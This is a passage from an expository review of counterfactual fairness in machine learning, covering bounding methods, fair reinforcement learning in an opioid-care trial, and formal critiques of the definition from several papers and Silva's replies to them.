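Under the same assumptions, the weighted average equals the best forecast of Y from the background variables alone, which is what the 2017 FairLearning algorithm tries to learn. The new method therefore doesn't raise the maximum accuracy of a fair predictor, but it makes that accuracy easier to reach because it can adjust an existing predictor without retraining. In simulations where every method had the true counterfactuals, Zhou and colleagues' method had lower error than both the 2017 approach and Zuo and colleagues' method. On data simulated from a model of the law school records, a variant that also trains on counterfactual records did better than both in error and total effect.

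### When the causal model is uncertain

All these methods pass errors in the causal model on to their predictions. Zhou and colleagues prove that small errors do limited harm. If the estimated counterfactual features are wrong by at most ε, and the predictor's output never changes by more than K times the change in its inputs, the total effect is at most Kε. But modellers usually can't measure ε, because they never see the true counterfactuals.

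*When Worlds Collide* handles this uncertainty by using several rival models, while Kilbertus and colleagues vary the strength of an unmeasured factor. In *PC-Fairness*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) assume only that the causal graph is known and calculate the smallest and largest unfairness compatible with the data.

They measure how much the probability of a positive decision changes when the protected attribute changes along chosen paths, for people with chosen characteristics. This measures counterfactual fairness when it includes all paths and all of a person's features, and a path-specific version when it includes fewer paths. They call a predictor fair if the change is no larger than a threshold, which they set at 0.1.

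The calculation works because a variable with few possible values can respond to its causes in only a few ways. If A and the decision both have two values, there are four types of people: those who always get a positive decision, those who never do, those whose decision equals A, and those whose decision is the opposite of A. Only the share of each type affects the result, however complicated the equations are. A linear program searches through all the shares that reproduce the observed data and finds the lowest and highest effect. But the number of types grows quickly, and a two-valued variable with four two-valued causes has 65,536 of them.

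Wu and colleagues compared their bounds with those of earlier methods on simulated data with no hidden common causes. The first row below gives a path-specific effect for the whole population, and the other rows give the counterfactual effect for four groups with different features.

| Case | True effect | Earlier bounds | New bounds | Verdict from new bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 0.179 | −0.261 to 0.266 | 0.177 to 0.184 | Unfair |
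| Group 1 | 0.344 | 0.088 to 0.505 | 0.088 to 0.505 | Undecided |
| Group 2 | −0.056 | −0.438 to −0.021 | −0.078 to −0.021 | Fair |
| Group 3 | 0.232 | −0.119 to 0.298 | 0.128 to 0.285 | Unfair |
| Group 4 | 0.080 | −0.210 to 0.207 | 0.011 to 0.150 | Undecided |

The new bounds settle three of the five cases, while the earlier bounds settle none. On the Adult data, the new bounds show that four of the eight groups are treated unfairly and one is treated fairly, but leave the other three undecided.

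The results are much weaker when a hidden factor influences several variables at once. In a second simulation with such a factor, all four intervals were exactly 1 wide and included zero. One ran from −0.455 to 0.545, for a true effect of 0.151. The data already determine the probability of a positive decision in the actual world, so a width of 1 means that they don't limit the probability in the counterfactual world at all. To learn anything about it, a modeller has to assume something about the hidden factor, such as the limit on its strength that Kilbertus and colleagues assume.

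### Repeated decisions

Loftus later co-wrote *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which applies counterfactual fairness to reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning system makes a series of decisions and learns a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, that maximises reward over time. The paper's example is PowerED, a 12-week trial for patients at risk of harm from opioids. Each week, a reinforcement learning system gave each patient a short automated call, a longer recorded call or a 20-minute call with a counsellor, based on the pain and opioid use the patient had reported.

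Such a system can be unfair even if it doesn't use ethnicity as an input. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions despite being more sensitive to pain. The system may therefore estimate that they need less help and assign them fewer calls with a counsellor. These decisions affect the patients' condition in later weeks, so the protected attribute acts directly and through the history of earlier decisions.

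Wang and colleagues call a policy counterfactually fair if it satisfies Definition 5 at every step, with both past actions and the background variables held fixed. To achieve this, they replace each week's record with a list of the states the patient would have had in each group, and replace the reward with an average over the groups. Both are the same whichever group the patient actually belongs to. They prove that any policy based on these new records is fair and that the best one uses the same rule every week, so standard algorithms can find it. *PyCFRL* (2025) is a Python library for this kind of preprocessing.

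Like the 2017 paper's Fair Add, the method assumes additive noise, meaning that each state is a function of its causes plus a background term. It also assumes that no hidden factor influenced both the choice of call and the patient's later condition, which holds in this trial because the system chose calls using only recorded information. Wang and colleagues report that their method greatly improves fair access to counselling in an analysis of data from the trial, which had itself used an ordinary system.

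A year later, the same team without Loftus relaxed the additive assumption in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). They assume only that, for any given group and history, a higher value of the background variable means a higher state. A patient then keeps the same rank in the counterfactual world. Suppose a Hispanic patient reports a pain score of 4, higher than 70 per cent of comparable Hispanic patients. If the score at that rank in the other group is 6, the patient's counterfactual score is 6. An additive model would shift all comparable patients' scores by the same amount, whereas this method can shift high scores more than low ones. Zhang and colleagues prove limits on the remaining unfairness and on the loss of reward. Their assumption is weaker than additivity, but patient data still cannot confirm it.

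## Formal disputes over the original definition

The methods described so far take Definition 5 as given. Other researchers have argued that it adds nothing to older criteria, that it misses real discrimination, that ordinary datasets cannot support it, or that it harms the people it should protect. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) replies to three of these critiques. Silva co-wrote the 2017 paper, and his three co-authors commented on the note.

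### The claim that it reduces to demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, tried to prove that the two criteria are nearly the same. One half of their argument starts from a counterfactually fair predictor that uses only background variables. If these have the same distribution in every group, so do the predictions, and demographic parity follows. Silva accepts this for the simplest setting. The implication can fail when the predictor also uses a feature that precedes the protected attribute and is correlated with it, and it fails for path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness. In the coursework example, Chiappa's correction leaves a woman's predicted mark 2 points below that of a man with the same background variables. The college considers that gap fair, but it violates demographic parity.

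The other half, their Theorem 4, states that any predictor that satisfies parity can be modified to be counterfactually fair. The modification relabels each person's prediction as that person's background variable, then defines a new predictor that outputs this variable unchanged. Changing a person's group does not change the variable, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

A hypothetical example shows why this result establishes little. An employer hires the best-qualified half of the men and chooses half of the women by lottery, which satisfies parity. The employer counts as fair under Theorem 4 because the theorem takes "hired" or "not hired" as a fixed background fact about each applicant. Yet a highly qualified woman who lost the lottery would certainly have been hired if she were a man.

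Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is specified by someone else. Their theorem lets them choose the model, so it is much narrower than the claim in their title. Silva objects that labelling a number computed from a prediction as a background variable does not make it a cause of the person's features.

He also gives a counterexample. Let X₀ and X₁ be the scores that the same person would get in group 0 and in group 1. Suppose both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation ρ is 0.5. The predictor standardises each score within its group, which here leaves the score as it is. Predictions then have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. For a member of group 0 who scores x, the counterfactual score follows

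$$X_1 \mid X_0 = x \;\sim\; N(\rho x,\; 1-\rho^2)$$

If the actual score is 2, the counterfactual score has mean 1 and variance 0.75. The actual prediction is then always 2, while the counterfactual prediction is 2 or higher only about 12 per cent of the time. Definition 5 requires the two distributions to match, so the predictor is unfair. Silva prints means of 1, but his formula is correct only if the means are 0. Rosenblatt and Witter recommend a benchmark that uses the same standardisation.

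Whether this predictor is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, which no experiment can reveal. If ρ is 1, the predictor is fair. A modeller who writes X = A + ε assumes that ρ is 1, because the equation gives a person the same error term ε in both worlds. Under this equation, a linear predictor that satisfies parity is also counterfactually fair. The dispute is therefore about causal assumptions, and Definition 5 reduces to parity only under strong ones.

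Rosenblatt and Witter also ran experiments on the law school data. Their two benchmarks, which rescale an ordinary regression's predictions within each group, had errors of 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for Level 2 and 0.908 for Level 3. Level 2 passed their statistical test of parity, but Level 3 failed it by a wide margin. Silva replies that such a test evaluates a fitted model, not the definition.

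An appendix to the 2017 paper notes that parity is a testable consequence of a model in which features and group determine the background variables exactly. The failed test therefore still counts against the causal model behind Fair Add, the more accurate of the two original fair predictors, if Rosenblatt and Witter rebuilt it correctly. Silva says he does not understand what their version, Level 3, does.

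They also want a fair predictor to rank people within each group in the same order as an unfair predictor. Their benchmarks do this, unlike the 2017 methods. Silva reran the comparison and found that the unfair regression's ranking poorly matches the order of students' actual grades, so there is little reason to preserve that ranking.

### When counterfactual fairness matches a group criterion

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show that how a dataset became biased determines which group criterion, if any, matches counterfactual fairness. Besides parity, they consider equalized odds and calibration. Equalized odds requires that people with the same recorded outcome receive positive predictions at the same rate in every group. Calibration requires that people with the same prediction have the outcome at the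 same rate in every group.

They tested three cases on the Adult data with an artificial protected attribute. The last column shows how much the groups still differ under the counterfactually fair predictor, measured by the criterion that matches each case.

| Source of bias | Example | Matching criterion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in recording the outcome | Police bias affects which crimes enter the records | Demographic parity | −0.0005 |
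| Selection by outcome | Illness and social status affect who has a lab test | Equalized odds | −0.0021 |
| Selection by features | Finances and group affect who uses a bank | Calibration | 0.0040 |

On the criteria that did not match, the gaps ranged from about 0.08 to 0.82 in size.

The equivalence depends on several assumptions. The protected attribute must share no causes with the other variables. Its link to the outcome must also be purely spurious, which means that once the group is known, only features that the group does not affect carry further information about the outcome. Finally, the causal graph must be "faithful", meaning that no effects cancel out exactly. Silva's counterexample violates this last condition because the group changes individual scores but leaves their overall distribution unchanged.

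A developer who trains a predictor to satisfy parity creates exact cancellation on purpose, so the usual defense of faithfulness, that such cancellation would be a coincidence, does not apply. The result is therefore safer for checking predictors than for building them. In the first case in the table, a predictor that violates parity cannot be counterfactually fair, but enforcing parity may not make a predictor counterfactually fair. Anthis and Veitch propose using the result for both purposes.

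They also question the idea that fairness reduces accuracy. They prove that the best counterfactually fair predictor is also the most accurate one on unbiased data under selection by features, and under selection by outcome if the outcome is equally common with and without the selection. In their test of selection by outcome, an unconstrained predictor's accuracy fell from 87.7 per cent on the biased data to 85.7 per cent on unbiased data, while the fair predictor's rose from 86.1 to 86.6 per cent.

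In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) assume that a hidden variable such as ability is independent of the group and can be determined exactly from a person's features and group. They prove that counterfactual fairness then means a stricter kind of parity, which must hold among people of equal ability.

Enforcing parity across the whole population does not ensure counterfactual fairness. In one simulation, a feature rises with ability in one group and falls with it in the other. A method that enforces overall parity matches the top scorers of the two groups, pairing the most able members of one with the least able members of the other. This method left a quarter of the original counterfactual unfairness. The new method left almost none, but its error was about 18 per cent larger.

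However, the proof changes what counts as the same person. Generali Lince and colleagues keep ability fixed but draw new noise, such as a distracting neighbour during homework, in both the actual and the counterfactual world. Definition 5 instead computes the actual prediction from the student's observed features, which already reflect good or bad luck. A predictor can therefore satisfy their version of the criterion but violate Definition 5.

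### Individuals, salaries and driving licences

In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) aim to measure how much of an observed disparity each causal mechanism produces, and to connect these measures to discrimination law in the United States and the European Union. According to Silva, they argue that Definition 5 does not concern individuals, because it compares distributions over everyone who shares a person's features and group. A strictly individual criterion would require the same prediction in the actual and counterfactual worlds for every setting of the background variables.

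Silva answers that the two versions differ only in "essentially useless scenarios", and a short argument supports him. An ordinary predictor gives a single output for each combination of features and group. The left side of Definition 5 therefore assigns probability 1 to one value, and the right side can match it only if practically everyone with those features in that group would receive the same value if their group were different.

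Definition 5 allows a change of group to alter a person's result only if the predictor adds randomness of its own. For example, the predictor might toss a coin for each applicant and reverse the meaning of heads for one group. Everyone then has an even chance in both the actual and counterfactual worlds, which satisfies Definition 5, although a change of group would reverse every result. The coin-toss predictor discussed earlier also satisfies the definition for this reason, unless a person's features record the toss. This objection concerns the definition itself but matters little in practice.

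Their salary example raises a harder question. As Silva restates it, A is an employee's gender, X is performance and Y is salary, with

$$X = -A + U_X, \qquad Y = A + X + U_Y$$

Substituting for X gives Y = U_X + U_Y, so gender has no overall effect on salary. With U_X = 5 and U_Y = 0, an employee of gender 0 performs at 5 and earns 5. The same employee with gender 1 would perform at 4 and still earn 5. Plečko and Bareinboim find this unsatisfactory because employees of gender 0 perform better for the same pay and the salary equation uses gender directly.

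Silva replies that the example contains no prediction. Definition 5 restricts a predictor that someone is building and was never meant to judge a salary that an employer has already set. He adds that a fair predictor of salary would be U_X, which equals A + X, and that the 2017 paper recommends using A to recover a background variable in the case of the car insurer.

This reply does not fully resolve the dispute, because the predictor A + X gives gender 1 the same one-point bonus as the salary equation, so anyone who objects to the salaries can object to the predictions. The predictor may also face a legal objection, since Plečko and Bareinboim describe disparate treatment doctrine as prohibiting the use of the protected attribute in a decision. Silva's better answer is that someone who accepts the effect of gender on performance should choose a path-specific version of the definition, which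 allows a predictor based on X alone. The salary dispute is therefore about how the definition is used, in particular which effects a modeller decides to remove.

Beigang (2020), in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, had already raised a similar objection to the definition. In Beigang's example, a transport department predicts accident rates from driving ability before it issues licences. A severe visual impairment lowers driving ability, so the predictions violate Definition 5, yet they seem fair. Beigang proposes allowing the protected attribute to affect the prediction as much as it affects the real outcome, but no more.

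This gives the expected result for licences. But if prejudiced employers cause members of one group to default on loans more often, the attribute affects default, and Beigang's rule allows the lender's decisions to reflect that effect. A path-specific version can allow the path through driving ability and still forbid the path through prejudice.

### Selection into the data

*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) criticises the models that people fit to apply the definition. These models usually assume that the background variables are independent of one another and that the protected attribute shares no causes with other variables. Together, the two assumptions imply ignorability, which means that if the men in the data had been born women, they would as a group look just like the women in the data. Randomised trials justify this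 kind of assumption because chance decides who receives the treatment.

Ignorability is not guaranteed in law school records. It would mean that every man who applied would also have gone to college, taken the entrance test and applied if he had been born a woman. Fawkes and colleagues imagine the same data from the 1950s, when many of those men would never have reached college as women. They accept that birth sex is close to random in the whole population, but show that selection into a dataset generally removes this randomness. They do not accept that race is close to random even in the whole population, because a child's race is correlated with family education, wealth and neighbourhood from birth.

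They demonstrate the failure with the Adult data. Women were 0.475 times as likely as men to enter the dataset. If ignorability held within it, a woman's chance of selection could be at most 0.475 times the chance she would have had as a man, so it could never exceed 0.475. But the dataset includes everyone in the census extract who meets fixed criteria, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year, so a woman who meets them is certain to be selected. Therefore, no model of the usual kind can have the right counterfactuals.

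This undermines the Adult experiments of Chiappa and of Nabi and Shpitser, whose methods need independent background variables to identify path-specific effects. Fawkes and colleagues prove that when a model of the usual kind does not fit, a predictor that is fair according to that model still satisfies demographic parity on the data, but they argue that it has no causal guarantee beyond that.

They illustrate the harm with a disability that halves the time a student can work. Someone who has it and still applies to law school is probably exceptional. But a model fitted only to applicants would equate this candidate with an average applicant who has no disability.

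Silva replies with a predictor that increases with both of a person's potential scores, the one with a disability and the one without it. Suppose two candidates each score 60. The first has the disability and would have scored 75 without it, while the second doesn't have it and would have scored 45 with it. Averaging each candidate's two scores gives 67.5 for the first and 52.5 for the second, so the first candidate gets credit for scoring 60 with the disability.

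The answer works if the counterfactual scores are right, but Fawkes and colleagues doubt that they are. Suppose only exceptional people with the disability apply, and they average 60, the same as the other applicants. A model fitted to the applicants would then find no effect of the disability and give both candidates a counterfactual score of 60. Silva proves only that the first candidate's prediction is at least as high as the second's, which allows a tie.

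He concedes much of the rest. He calls the paper excellent, fully agrees that selection bias is extremely important, and says the critique could have gone further, since changes in selection also damage ordinary prediction. He denies only that the definition requires modellers to protect every cause of a protected attribute, and he accepts the blame for a confusing paragraph about this, which the authors added after discussion with reviewers. But the dispute is over assumptions, and the critics are right on this point. Dropping the requirement does not solve the problem, because the modeller must then describe how the background variables depend on the attribute, and the data do not show this.

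Silva also raises his own objection, that a fair prediction does not remove the obstacles a disabled student or a business owner facing prejudice will meet after being granted admission or a loan. The applicant may therefore fail and bear the consequences. He proposes that institutions share the risk, for example through public funds for lenders or easier transfers between university programmes.

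### Dominated policies and the admissions lottery

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when an institution's decisions must satisfy a causal definition of fairness. Its main theorem covers counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness and two definitions that compare admission rates among people with the same potential outcomes. One of these two, counterfactual equalized odds, requires groups to have equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and equal rates among those who would not.

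They prove that policies meeting any of these definitions are almost always "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that there is another policy within the admissions budget that every decision-maker in a certain class would prefer. These decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank them within each group, and differ only in how much they value diversity. "Almost always" means that the exceptions form a negligible set among all possible distributions of applicants, once degenerate cases are excluded. The general theorem does not cover a fifth definition, counterfactual predictive parity, for which they prove domination only under narrower conditions.

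In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, each definition produced fewer graduates and a less diverse class than the college could have had by setting a separate admission threshold for each group. The theorem covers only decision-makers who don't value equal treatment across counterfactual worlds for its own sake, so it establishes that the constraint leads to worse outcomes by their standards, but not whether equal treatment justifies the loss.

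The admissions result is more severe. Suppose the college sees only race and a test score, and any score could have been any other had the applicant's race been different. Counterfactual fairness then requires the college to admit everyone with the same probability. The proof starts with the applicant who has the highest chance of admission, p. That applicant's average chance over all counterfactual scores must also be p. Since no applicant has a chance above p, applicants in the other group must have a chance of exactly p at every score. The same argument, starting from an applicant in that group, shows that everyone in the first group also has a chance of p. If the college also records age, and race does not affect age, it may admit by age but still not by test score.

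The result does not hold when race shifts every score by the same amount. In the entrance test with the ten-point penalty, for example, setting a threshold of 65 for one group and 55 for the other is counterfactually fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider constant shifts unusual in practice, because race probably affects scores in complicated and varied ways.

Silva's note does not discuss the paper by Nilforoshan and colleagues, but its distinction between predictions and decisions is relevant to it. Silva argues that Definition 5 restricts predictions, and that a college can then combine fair predictions with other aims, such as a minimum intake of students from a particular background. Nilforoshan and colleagues say that they study decisions. They had reason to, since Silva acknowledges that the 2017 abstract used "prediction" and "decision" interchangeably.

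The distinction between predictions and decisions partly answers the domination theorem, because whether the theorem applies depends on how the predictions are used. If a college adjusts its decisions after making fair predictions, those decisions need not satisfy Definition 5, so the theorem no longer applies. But applicants then lose the guarantee of fairness in the decisions that affect them. If the college instead admits everyone whose fair prediction is above a single cut-off, its decisions also satisfy Definition 5 and the theorem applies in full.

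The distinction does not answer the lottery result, because the proof works equally well if p is a predicted grade instead of a chance of admission. Silva's counterexample to Rosenblatt and Witter meets the proof's condition, since with a correlation of 0.5 a person with any actual score could have had any other score. In that example, a predictor computed from score and group is exactly fair only if it gives everyone the same prediction. Modellers can avoid this by assuming that each person keeps the same error term in both worlds, but Silva found that under that assumption parity was enough to make a linear predictor counterfactually fair.
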